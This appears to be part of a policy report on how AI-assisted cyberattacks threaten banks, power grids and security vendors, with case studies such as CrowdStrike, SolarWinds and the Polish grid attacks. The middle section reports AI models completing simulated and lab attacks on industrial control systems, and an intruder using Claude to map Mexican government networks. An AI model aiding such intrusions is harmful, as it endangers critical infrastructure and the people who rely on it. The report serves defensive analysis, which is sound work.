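Central banks are the strongest protection against a shortage of cash because they can create as much of their own currency as banks need to borrow. But they normally lend only against collateral, assets that the borrower hands over as security, and handing it over requires working software. The ECB reports that when the eurozone's payment system (T2) and securities settlement system (T2S) failed together, banks had difficulty making their collateral available. An attack that stopped both kinds of system would therefore make it harder for banks to borrow from the central bank at the time they most needed cash.

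Manual processing works well for one supplier's customers but badly for a whole currency area. A small number of payments make up much of the total value, so staff can transfer most of the money by sending the largest payments first, but smaller ones such as pensions would still be delayed.

Exchanges can also halt trading, which gives firms time to find out what happened and prevents panicked selling. The Tokyo Stock Exchange closed for a full day in October 2020 after a hardware fault and a failed switch to its backup, then reopened the next morning without a crisis. A long halt is more dangerous because investors who need cash cannot sell their shares and may have to sell whatever they can still trade.

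Indirect evidence suggests that strict supervision makes banks safer. Cuadros-Solas, Chiarella and colleagues (2026), in *Cyberattacks, Banking Stability and the Value of Supervisory Strictness*, found that shares in banks that had suffered cyberattacks before the 2023 banking crisis did better during it than shares in other banks. They think supervisors had been stricter with these banks, which left them less exposed to the weaknesses behind the crisis. The banks may also have become more careful on their own after an attack.

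The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. According to Adrian and colleagues, it is among the world's most comprehensive rules of this kind. It requires financial firms to manage technology risks, plan for recovery, and report major incidents within a day of learning of them. Selected firms must also let skilled testers attack their live systems, normally at least once every three years. European authorities directly oversee the largest technology suppliers, and in November 2025 they named 19 of them, including the main cloud companies.

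These rules address the right weaknesses, but banks are tested infrequently. AI models have become much better at attacking networks since early 2025, yet a bank that passed its test then might not face another until 2028. Many banks also run old software that they cannot replace quickly, even under DORA. The ESRB notes that such systems are hard to secure because their designers often did not have security in mind.

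Firms also have to divide their money between keeping attackers out and surviving a successful attack. *Cybersecurity and financial stability* (Anand, Duley and Gai, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between protection and resilience. If AI makes some successful attacks much more likely, resilience deserves a larger share of the money. A tested backup also helps against hardware faults and bad updates, which have caused more trouble at T2 than attackers. *Europe's Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week* (PYMNTS) reports that T2 failed again on 29 June and 6 July 2026, both times because of a recent software update. The second outage lasted less than an hour.

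The buffers have worked well in outages of a few hours. They have not been comparably tested against a deliberate attack lasting several days on a system like T2 or a large clearing house, and the TARGET outage suggests that some of them would fail together.

### Small banks and poorer countries

Many security costs do not shrink with the size of the firm. A monitoring team that costs $2 million a year takes up 0.02% of revenue at a bank that earns $10 billion, but 4% at one that earns $50 million. The ESRB lists defensive software, staff and dealing with regulators among these fixed costs. Small banks also find it harder to hire specialists, and the ESRB suggests they could share AI defences through existing industry schemes.

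Small banks may suffer most, and they may also endanger the system. Eisenbach and colleagues tested the second possibility by looking for groups of small banks whose failure to send payments would impair at least one of the largest banks.

| Banks in the group | Share of days on which such a group existed |
|---|---|
| American banks with assets under $10 billion | 9% |
| American banks with assets under $50 billion | 40% |
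| American banks and branches of foreign banks, each with assets under $10 billion | 72% |

These percentages are not probabilities of a crisis, because an attacker would have to stop the right banks on the right day. But small banks often buy their core software from the same few suppliers, and a flaw in that software could stop many of them without the attacker having to choose targets. Large and small banks would also be of limited help to each other in such a case. A large bank's own defences do not protect it when payments from other banks fail to arrive, and it can only replace those payments with cash.

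The shortage of money and specialists in poorer countries can affect even their central institutions. An attack on Lesotho's central bank in December 2023 disrupted the national payment system and stopped domestic banks from making transactions. Eisenbach and colleagues recount that in 2016 thieves used fraudulent messages to transfer over $100 million from the New York account of Bangladesh's central bank.

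Central banks in poorer countries can lend their own currency in an emergency but have a limited supply of dollars, which local banks may need to pay for imports and foreign debts. The same outage could therefore be harder to survive there than in the United States, but it would probably do less damage to the global financial system because foreign banks rely on much smaller payments from these countries.

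### What supervisors have done since April 2026

Officials at first responded to Mythos mostly with questions and plans. Reuters reported in April that the ECB intended to ask banks about the new model's risks. Aldasoro and colleagues write that the G7 committed in May to share more information, identify good practices, map the cyber risks of AI models and better prepare the financial sector. The Financial Stability Board's plans for 2026 include reviewing national rules on cyber resilience and updating its own principles, according to Adrian and colleagues.

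Supervisors had already run tests that assume a successful attack. In 2024 the ECB gave 109 banks a scenario in which all preventive measures had failed and attackers had damaged the databases of the banks' main systems. All the banks had to describe how they would respond, and 28 also had to carry out an actual recovery test. The ECB found that the banks generally had suitable plans but needed to improve them.

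That test is still relevant to AI despite its date, because recovering from a damaged database is much the same whether a person or a model found the flaw. Aldasoro and colleagues want newer exercises to include a break-in through a supplier's software and to give defenders less time. The ESRB also thinks authorities may have to adjust their stress tests to account for the new AI models.

A harder exercise would have many banks restore their systems in the same week, competing for the same suppliers and specialists. It could also make the payment system or the central bank's lending facility unavailable for part of that week. Banks that can recover when only they are hit might then find that their plans depend on the same engineers, or on credit from each other.

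After the 2025 outage, the ECB drew up 20 measures for payment systems, covering monitoring, backup arrangements, decision-making and communication. It had carried out most of them by the end of that year. For 2026 it planned to let the most important users of T2 connect through two network providers, so that they could still send payments if one provider failed.

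## How exposed energy systems are

Power stations have to generate electricity at almost the same moment as customers use it. An electricity grid can therefore fail in seconds, and restarting it can take days. But known cyberattacks have so far caused only short, local blackouts, largely because stopping the supply of power is much harder than breaking into an energy company's computers.

### How operators control a grid

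High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity from power stations across a country, and substations lower the voltage for the distribution lines that serve homes and firms. When generation matches demand, the current alternates at a steady frequency, 50 times a second in Europe and 60 in North America. If a large power station stops, the frequency falls, and other generators must make up the difference within seconds. A surplus is also dangerous, and SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* quotes the energy researcher Ed Hirs warning that the frequency can become unstable when large customers suddenly disconnect.

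Sensors in each substation measure voltage and current and detect whether the circuit breakers, which are large switches, are open or closed. A controller sends these readings to a control room, where operators monitor the network and send commands back. The software for this is called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Protective relays work without the control room. Each one monitors a line or machine and opens a breaker within a fraction of a second if it detects a fault, such as a tree touching a line.

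| Part | Normal job | What an attacker could do with a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Measures voltage and current | Send false readings |
| Substation controller | Passes readings up and commands down | Hide or switch off one site |
| Protective relay | Disconnects faulty equipment | Disconnect healthy equipment, or let a fault damage it |
| Control-room software | Shows the whole network and sends commands | Switch off many sites, or hide a problem from operators |
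| Office network | Billing, email and planning | Look for a route into the other systems |

The substation computer with the flawed library for compressed files only collects readings. An attacker who took it over could keep the control room from seeing one site, but to cut off the power, the attacker would also have to break into the controllers or the control room.

### Why flaws stay open, and why attackers may not need them

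Many power plants shut down for major maintenance once a year or less. If a patch arrives a month after a yearly shutdown, the operator may have to choose between an extra shutdown and running unpatched for eleven months.

Some weaknesses have no patch. Many protocols for sending commands between control devices date from a time when private cables connected the devices, and engineers assumed that anyone on the cable was authorised to be there. A controller that uses such a protocol carries out any correctly formed command without checking who sent it. Because the controller was designed to work this way, its owner can only replace it or restrict who can reach it.

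An attacker who can already send commands to such a controller gains little from a new flaw in it. A flaw in the firewall or remote-access device in front of it is much more useful. AI is therefore likely to endanger the grid more by finding flaws in this ordinary network equipment, which can take over a year to patch, than by finding flaws in the controllers.

### Why a break-in rarely causes a blackout

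Two substations with the same model of controller may have different wiring, settings and labels. An attacker has to learn which of hundreds of breakers matter in a particular network and what happens when several open together. Outsiders usually have to steal this information.

Relays and mechanical safety devices prevent many harmful commands from damaging equipment. For example, a steam turbine usually has a separate mechanism that cuts off the steam if the turbine spins too fast. But modern relays are small computers, so attackers may be able to tamper with them too.

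Grids also have spare capacity. Operators normally run a grid so that it can withstand the sudden loss of any one line or power station. Continental Europe's connected grid has enough fast reserves to cover a loss of 3 gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of two of its largest nuclear reactors. If the loss is greater, relays automatically disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest. If remote control fails, staff can often drive to a substation and work the breakers by hand.

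AI does not reduce this spare capacity. It is more likely to replace some of the specialists an attacker would need to understand a plant, and several tests in 2026 examined whether it can.

### What AI models have done to control equipment

Cooling Tower is a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system, built for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* describes its goal as disrupting the control software of a power plant. In AISI's first published results, from March, the best models completed fewer than two steps on average. The first version of Mythos could not finish the attack in April, but AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking operational technology. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 and Mythos both got stuck on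 the ordinary IT steps that come before the control system.

The newer version of Mythos finished in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported in May. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network was small and undefended, and the model started inside it. (The harder Zero Energy simulation has no power equipment, despite its name.)

The consulting firm Booz Allen used real equipment in an isolated laboratory in Virginia that imitated a factory, with hundreds of devices, several kinds of controller and a robotic arm. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the firm used two leading models, which it did not name. It gave them the boundaries of the network and general instructions, but no technical documents. The models needed a person's approval before exploiting a flaw or moving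 anything.

The models achieved all eight goals Booz Allen set. In one run, a model needed just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network into the control zone, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In another, a model changed the wrong copy of an operator's screen, noticed that nothing had happened, found the copy in use and tried again. It also found that one SCADA gateway had open connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. An attacker at that gateway could have sent commands to the controllers while showing the operators false readings.

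The models did most of this without new flaws, mainly by using default passwords and the devices' own protocols. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but the models replaced several specialists and days of work. Firewalls and segmentation slowed them down, and a local setting once prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. It is unclear how much of this would apply to a grid, where an attacker would have to coordinate attacks on many sites with different equipment.

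AI models may still be weak at planning attacks. The security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems from information it supplied. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the best three produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts, compared with 36% for the best open-weight model. However, Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* reports that the best three succeeded completely in only 18–32% of attempts. Some plans assumed access that the attacker did not have, and others left out essential steps, though omitting even one relay may make a blackout plan fail.

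Both companies sell security services to the kind of firms they are warning, and neither named the models it tested, so others cannot easily repeat the work. But there has been at least one similar attempt on a real target. In an attack on Mexican government organisations, an intruder relied mainly on Claude to map the networks, and the model identified a water utility's management interface as a possible way into its control systems. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, found no evidence that the attacker reached those systems.

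Energy companies got the same tools late. Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Duke Energy and other American utilities spent months asking for access to the strongest models and received it only in late summer. They are now searching their systems for flaws, and Dragos is using Mythos to check its own products. These searches could help most with the remote-access equipment that attackers tend to use first.

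### Blackouts and break-ins since 2003

| Event | Who lost supply | Time to restore | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | About 50 million people | Up to four days in parts of the US | Faulty alarm software, lines touching trees, poor coordination |
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 225,000 customers | 1–6 hours | Attackers used stolen logins to open breakers |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Part of Kyiv, about a fifth of its demand | About an hour | Purpose-built malicious software opened breakers |
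| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | No electricity customers; many petrol stations ran dry | About five days until restart | Ransomware after a stolen password |
| Poland, 2025 | None | No interruption to customers | Exposed remote access and default passwords |

A software flaw helped cause the North American grid's largest blackout in 2003, though nobody had attacked the grid. Two parts of an Ohio company's alarm program could try to change the same data at the same time, and on 14 August this stopped the alarms. The backup server took over and also failed. For almost an hour and a half, the operators did not know that their alarms had failed, while three major lines sagged into overgrown trees and switched off. Power then moved to other lines and overloaded them. Relays disconnected lines and generators to protect them from damage, which spread the blackout across eight states and Ontario within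 minutes.

The 2003 flaw did harm because it disabled the alarms on a day when the operators badly needed them. An attacker who disabled a control room's alarms in the same way would still need something else to go wrong with the grid, or would have to cause it.

In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the intruders spent months preparing inside the networks of three electricity distribution companies. They opened breakers at about 30 substations, damaged remote-control equipment and flooded a call centre. Crews drove to the substations to restore power, which may take longer in grids with fewer staff and more automation.

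A year later, attackers wrote software that could send grid commands by itself. It included a tool to disable protective relays by exploiting a flaw their maker had patched in 2015, but the tool failed because of a programming error. Dragos later argued that the attackers had wanted operators to restore power without working relays and so damage their own equipment. A model that tests and repairs its own tools, as those in Booz Allen's laboratory did, might well have caught the error.

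Criminals locked Colonial Pipeline's office computers but, as far as anyone knows, did not attack its control equipment. The company still shut down its pipeline, which carried about 45% of the US East Coast's fuel, partly because it feared the attack might spread. Good segmentation can prevent such a shutdown only if managers trust it enough to keep operating.

### The attacks on Poland

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

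The attackers entered through firewalls that were exposed to the internet and did not require multi-factor authentication. Some of these firewalls had also had known flaws for long periods. Rzeczpospolita's *Polska energetyka pod pręgierzem cyberzagrożenia. Jak doszło do ataku?* (2026) reports that companies commonly reused accounts and passwords across many sites, which allowed the attackers to target over 30 sites without finding a new way into each.

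The attackers damaged controllers at the wind and solar farms and cut off communication with the grid operator, but the farms kept generating. Analysis showed that losing the output of all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid. At the heating plant, intruders had been stealing data since March. Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) reports that security software detected and blocked the program they released to destroy the plant's data.

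A second heat and power plant, which serves 50,000 people, came closer to an outage. *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Through APN* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how the attackers went from a wind farm into a private mobile network that the regional grid operator managed, and from there reached a controller at the plant that still had its default password. They briefly stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system. No customers lost power, but the route is worrying because a poorly protected wind farm gave access to another company's power station. The investigation took more than three months, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

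Experts at first disagreed about who was responsible. The Hacker News' *CERT Polska Details Coordinated Cyber Attacks on 30+ Wind and Solar Farms* (2026) reports that CERT Polska pointed to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos suspected Sandworm, a different Russian state group. Britain and the EU blamed the FSB in July, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026). AI seems to have played only a small part. CERT Polska suspects that a language model wrote some of the data-destroying program that the attackers used against a manufacturing company the same day.

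In July 2026 suspected Iranian hackers shut down a small British power plant for four days. Business Today's *Landmark hit* quotes a government source who called the site "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". As in Poland, the plant's own defences failed but the grid's spare capacity protected customers, who noticed nothing. That protection weakens if attackers can hit many such plants at once.

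### Lloyd's blackout scenario

The insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge imagined a much worse attack in *Business Blackout* (2015). In their scenario, malicious software gets into the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States and stays hidden until the attackers activate it. It then physically damages 50 of the region's nearly 700 large generators. The grid collapses, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, lose power. Some areas recover within a day, but others wait weeks. Lloyd's put the cost to the American economy at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in an extreme version with 100 damaged generators.

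The loss of 50 generators could plausibly leave 93 million people without power, since the 2003 blackout also spread far beyond the first faults. Physically damaging the generators would be harder. Engineers at a US government laboratory showed in 2007 that commands alone could destroy a diesel generator, but the attackers in the scenario have to do this to 50 large machines, which may have different makers, settings and safety devices. They also have to stay hidden for months in dozens of companies.

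Without the damage to generators, the outage would probably last for days at most, as in 2003, and would cost far less. Better AI models could reduce the research needed to adapt an attack to each generator. They could also help defenders find the malware before anyone activates it, and mechanical safety devices would still be in place. Lloyd's called the scenario improbable but technically possible. It is useful for estimating what insurers might owe after a long blackout, but gives little evidence of how likely one is.

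### Solar inverters and other connected devices

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Many inverters connect to an online service that lets their maker monitor them, change their settings and install updates. An attacker who controlled the service might be able to switch off many inverters at once, without knowing anything about individual substations.

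Suppose a manufacturer's service controls 2 million home solar systems, each producing 3 kW on a sunny afternoon. Together they supply 6 GW, so switching off half of them would use up continental Europe's 3 GW reserve. Switching off all of them could cause relays to disconnect other customers, though it would not necessarily black out the continent. Regulators would closely scrutinise a single power station of that size, but not an individual home system.

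In 2025 the security company Forescout reported 46 new flaws in the products of three major inverter makers, some of which could have let attackers take over inverters through the makers' online services. Forescout did not need a frontier model to find them, and a cheap AI search may find more. The makers can repair their services quickly and send patches to inverters far faster than an operator can update a substation. They can reduce the risk further by updating inverters in small groups and by building in a local limit on how quickly many of them can switch off.

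Large data centres could cause a similar problem by suddenly cutting their demand. NERC, the grid reliability body, examined about 33 GW of data-centre load and found that grid models could not predict how 77% of it would behave during a disturbance, according to SAN. If a flawed update or an attack made many centres disconnect at once, electricity supply would suddenly far exceed demand.

Many energy companies also share other suppliers. T&D World's *The Case for Embedding Cybersecurity in Grid Modernization* cites a 2024 study that linked 45% of breaches in the American energy sector to third parties. The study linked 67% of those, or about 30% of all the breaches, to software and IT suppliers. Inverter services are probably the more dangerous dependency, though, because they can directly change how much electricity reaches the grid.

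### What the rules require

Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* explains that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) enforces NERC's mandatory standards for the North American high-voltage grid. For the more important systems, operators must check for new patches at least every 35 days, and then have another 35 days to install each one or plan another way to reduce the risk. This schedule is reasonable for equipment that needs careful testing, but it can leave systems open for ten weeks to an attacker who needs only hours to turn a patch into an exploit. The deadlines do not apply to systems rated "low impact", and the standards exclude most local distribution.

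FERC's audits in 2026 suggest that some of those ratings don't reflect how much generation one centre controls. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that new plants had started running before their owners registered them, that suppliers or affiliated companies controlled groups of plants, and that shared control centres had low-impact ratings. A centre that controls at least 1,500 megawatts of generation normally faces stricter rules. If a supplier ran ten 60-megawatt solar farms for each of three owners, it would control 1,800 megawatts, but an assessor who looked at each owner's farms separately would count only 600.

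Britain has a similar gap. The power plant that stopped in July was far too small for its owner to be legally required to report cyber incidents. The government briefed energy companies' chief executives afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). A reporting threshold based on the size of one site could delay the discovery of a campaign against hundreds of small ones, though it makes sense for ordinary faults.

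Most of the official advice in 2026 was basic. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that, after the Polish attacks, American agencies told operators to change default passwords immediately and require suppliers to do the same. After attacks on American water utilities, the FBI advised taking controllers off the public internet, according to ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant*. This advice fits the evidence, because attackers have mostly exploited weaknesses that owners left unfixed. It would be less effective against a new flaw in a properly configured firewall, where only further segmentation behind it would help.

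Small utilities may struggle to do even this much. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that some rural ones, including a few that supply military bases, have one person working on IT, according to Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting US undersecretary of energy. He also thinks hackers have probably already entered the office networks of critical infrastructure and are waiting for a useful moment. A group linked to China kept its access to a small Massachusetts utility for more than 300 days without causing any disruption. The Energy Department has since begun Project Armor, a five-year programme to assess and strengthen important energy sites (MeriTalk, *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid*). Five years is quick for replacing grid equipment but slow compared with the progress of AI models, so for much of that time small utilities will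 depend on basic precautions and on the spare capacity of the grid around them.

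## How exposed the cybersecurity industry is

Banks, hospitals and power companies often buy security products from the same vendors. These products have broad control over the machines they protect, so a single faulty one can stop work in many sectors at the same time, as happened once by accident. Attackers have also used flaws in security products and a trusted update to enter the networks of organisations that thought they were well protected.

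### Security products as shared dependencies

A program that detects intruders on a laptop has to monitor every other program, so its maker often puts part of it in the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls everything else. When an ordinary program such as a word processor has a serious error, Windows closes only that program, but a serious error in the kernel stops the whole computer.

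| Product | What it can reach | How updates usually arrive | How it could harm many customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint protection (software that guards laptops and servers) | Everything on the machine | Automatically, often daily | A bad update stops all the machines together |
| Firewalls and remote-access gateways | The network behind them | The owner installs them, often late | Attackers exploit one flaw in many networks |
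| Tools for monitoring or managing a network | Many machines, sometimes with stored passwords | From the maker, through the owner | A malicious update gives attackers trusted access |

Cybersecurity products can be updated too quickly or too slowly. Endpoint software may change before any customer has tested the new version, while a known flaw in a firewall may go unpatched for a year because installing the fix requires a restart that takes the office offline.

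The ESRB says that European financial firms buy services such as cybersecurity, cloud computing and AI models from a limited number of providers. Airlines and hospitals use some of the same providers.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike's endpoint program, Falcon, receives two kinds of update. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released new versions of the program in stages and let cautious customers stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage the release of small files describing new attack methods, which contained settings rather than program code and were meant to keep up with attackers.

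In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of detection rule with 21 fields, but by mistake its Falcon software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), testing missed this because the test rules accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never had to read the missing value. The first rules sent to customers did the same. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value in field 21. Falcon read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. An automatic checker had approved the rule because it was written as if Falcon supplied 21 values.

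CrowdStrike sent the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to businesses that run critical services.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had crashed. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes how somebody had to repair each affected computer by hand. At 15 minutes per machine, 8.5 million repairs would take over 2 million hours of work.

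CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Falcon's Windows installations were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages make the recovery look faster than it was because they include machines that never crashed. If a third of the installations had crashed, for example, the 3% still offline on 24 July would have been 9% of those that crashed.

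Tully and colleagues measured the effect on American hospitals by checking from outside whether their internet services responded. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, all of which used the same brand of patient-record software. One type of connection to those records normally failed about six times a day across the sample, but failed 128 times on 19 July. Of the roughly 1,100 services that went down, 239 directly concerned patients, including access to scans and fetal monitoring. Most disruptions ended within six hours, but about 8% of those found by scanning hospital networks lasted more than two days. The method cannot show whether staff found another way to get the information or whether any patient was harmed.

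The estimate of more than $5 billion in losses comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), which covers the 500 largest American companies except Microsoft. About 125 of them suffered disruption. Healthcare companies lost $1.9 billion, banks $1.1 billion and six airlines about $860 million. The airlines lost almost 0.5% of their yearly revenue, while manufacturers lost about 0.001%. Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10–20% of the total.

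Parametrix's estimate is approximate at best, because the company sells insurance against outages and published the figure within five days. Delta Air Lines put its own losses at more than $500 million, according to Fortune (2024), which would be over half of Parametrix's total for all six airlines, but Delta was seeking damages at the time and had a reason to estimate high.

The CrowdStrike outage was extremely broad but fairly short, and the main payment systems kept working. CrowdStrike knew within hours which file to remove, and the data on the machines was intact. An attacker who controlled the same update channel could do more damage by erasing the data. Customers would then have to rebuild millions of machines from backups, and many would need the same specialists at the same time.

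CrowdStrike now sends detection rules to small groups first and lets customers decide when to receive them. Microsoft now requires its security partners to release updates gradually and monitor them. If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to 1% of the affected machines and then stopped, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Releasing rules in stages makes some customers wait for new protection. If each of two trial stages lasts four hours, most customers get a new rule eight hours late, and AI-assisted attackers have sometimes needed less than four hours to break in. The delay still seems worthwhile for routine rules. During a fast-moving attack, a security company might reasonably skip a stage, but it would again risk a failure like the one in July 2024.

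Moving security software out of the kernel would avoid part of this dilemma. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) said that selected partners would soon start testing a way to run such software like an ordinary app. A mistake would then be less likely to stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike warned in 2024 that much work remained before a strong security product could do without the kernel entirely.

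### SolarWinds and the trusted update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program for monitoring and managing networks. Orion holds the same kind of privileged position as a security product, though it is not one in the narrow sense. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, says that Russia's foreign intelligence service had entered SolarWinds' network by January 2019.

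The intruders studied how SolarWinds made its software, then altered the automated process that turns source code into a finished program so that it added a hidden way in. They left the source code that the company's programmers wrote and reviewed unchanged. They tested the method in October 2019 and then put the malicious code into versions of Orion that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020. Customers who installed these updates were following normal security advice.

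An AI model searching Orion's source code for flaws would not have found the malicious code, because it was not there. To find it, somebody would have had to examine the finished program, or build the program twice in separate places and compare the results. SolarWinds later adopted a version of the second approach, using three separate build systems with different login details for each.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, and news reports often gave this as the number of victims. SolarWinds estimated in 2021 that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through it. Some customers never installed the download, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the hidden code could not contact the attackers. Of the rest, only a very small proportion showed any communication with the attackers.

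In February 2021 the White House gave a similar count of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, MeriTalk reported. This may not match SolarWinds' figure exactly, because the campaign also got into networks in other ways.

Fewer than 1% of the customers who downloaded the update suffered a real intrusion. This was mostly because the attackers were selective, rather than because the other customers' defences stopped them. The attackers were spies who wanted particular information, and each extra intrusion risked discovery. The attackers behind NotPetya also controlled a trusted update, but they wanted to destroy data and were not selective in the same way.

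Spies also had to limit the number of victims because following up each intrusion took skilled people. AI weakens that limit, as the ARTEX campaigns suggest. In a similar operation today, the attackers could use models to explore thousands of networks and identify the interesting ones. More victims would still raise the risk of detection, so a large increase is plausible for criminals but less so for a careful intelligence service.

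SolarWinds could not determine how the intruders first got in. It thought the most likely explanations were that they exploited a zero-day in another company's product, guessed a password, or tricked an employee. Of these, AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would make only the zero-day attack much easier.

### Flaws in firewalls and gateways

Flaws in security companies' own products also create exposure. A remote-access gateway, for example, has to accept connections from the internet so that staff can log in from outside. An attacker who exploits a flaw in it may therefore not need a password or a mistake by an employee. Owners often cannot install endpoint protection on the gateway, which makes an intruder there hard to detect.

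Pesoli and colleagues cite Google's count of 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, of which 48% were in technology for businesses. That category is broader than security products, but in Google's count for the previous year, security and networking products accounted for 20 of the 33 zero-days in business technology.

Verizon's 2025 report found that 22% of the breaches that began with an exploited flaw involved edge devices or remote-access gateways, up from 3% a year earlier. Since exploited flaws began about a fifth of all breaches, these devices account for roughly 4% of the total. The share is higher among the more serious cases that the security company Mandiant investigates. Exploited flaws began a third of those where it could identify the way in, and the four flaws it saw most often were all in products from security or remote-access companies. Edge devices and remote-management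 tools make up 44% of CISA's additions for 2026, which suggests that attackers still prefer such targets.

Even CISA, the US agency that advises others on cybersecurity, has been breached. In January 2024 it ordered federal agencies to disconnect a widely used Ivanti gateway within about two days because attackers were exploiting flaws in it. CISA later disclosed that intruders had used Ivanti flaws to get into two of its own systems, which it took offline.

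Patching a flaw does not remove an intruder who has already used it. GAO describes this problem in the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers, when about 400,000 customers worldwide were at risk. The attackers installed small programs that let them return after the owners had patched the flaws. An organisation that patches its gateway late therefore also has to search the network behind it for intruders, and a small organisation may have no staff able to do this.

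AI will probably increase the cybersecurity industry's exposure before it reduces it, because attackers can use one exploit for a popular gateway to enter many networks whose owners are slow to patch. Gateway makers can search for flaws before attackers do, but they cannot install the patches for customers who manage their own devices.

### The catalogue that defenders share

Defenders also depend on a few public institutions. When a maintainer patches the compressed-file library, the flaw's CVE number lets a bank's scanning software match the patch to the flaw on its payment server. Without it, two suppliers might describe the same flaw differently, and the bank might fix it twice or not at all.

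On 15 April 2025 MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme, warned that its government funding would expire the next day. CISA, which pays for the programme, extended the contract at the last moment for 11 months. Some members of the programme's board announced a new foundation that could take it over, and the EU opened its own vulnerability database in May. These alternatives offer some protection if the funding lapses, but catalogues that give the same vulnerability different numbers could recreate the confusion that CVE was meant to end.

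The extension's end date in March 2026 passed without a shutdown, and the catalogue has since grown faster than ever. It still depends on one American agency's budget, which is a weakness. A short lapse in funding would make patches harder to track just as their number was rising sharply, though people could still write them.

NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, adds details to CVE entries, such as severity scores and machine-readable lists of affected products. In February 2024 it cut this work back sharply, and by September more than 18,000 entries were waiting. NIST later returned to its old pace, but submissions had risen by about a third, so the backlog kept growing.

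In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry. It now prioritises flaws that attackers already exploit and those in software that is especially critical or used by the US government. This is a sensible way to ration the work, because attackers use very few flaws. But a list of flaws that attackers already exploit doesn't help the first victims of a new exploit, and a foreign utility may run equipment that no American agency uses. Large banks can buy the missing details from commercial databases, but a small hospital that relies on free data probably can't afford to.

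The change could also make AI's influence harder to measure. Aldasoro and colleagues counted critical flaws using this database, and such counts will understate the increase if more new entries lack a score.

Google paid researchers a record $17 million for reporting flaws in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, according to Pesoli and colleagues. But Aldasoro and colleagues write that most such reward programmes are now reducing their payments, as frontier models make flaws cheaper to find. Lower rewards could discourage worthless reports, but also tempt someone who finds a valuable flaw to sell it elsewhere.

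### Why cybersecurity shares fell

Aldasoro and colleagues found that the shares of several cybersecurity companies fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos, even though one might expect a more dangerous internet to benefit companies that sell protection. They measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's movement that the wider market does not explain. If a share that normally rises 1.2% when the Nasdaq 100 index rises 1% instead falls 3%, its abnormal return is −4.2%.

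Most observers thought investors feared that AI would make existing security products obsolete. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest a more benign explanation in a footnote, which is that customers may need fewer outside products because the new models strengthen their own defences. Sales would fall in either case, so share prices can't be used to tell which explanation is right. They also don't show whether customers will be safer, because investors care about a security company's profits and not its customers' losses.

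The measurement covers only about a week after the announcement. It starts from prices on 6 April, after information about Mythos had leaked, so it leaves out any earlier fall. The companies whose shares fell included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both had early access to the model. Investors apparently did not think this advantage would make up for the new competition.

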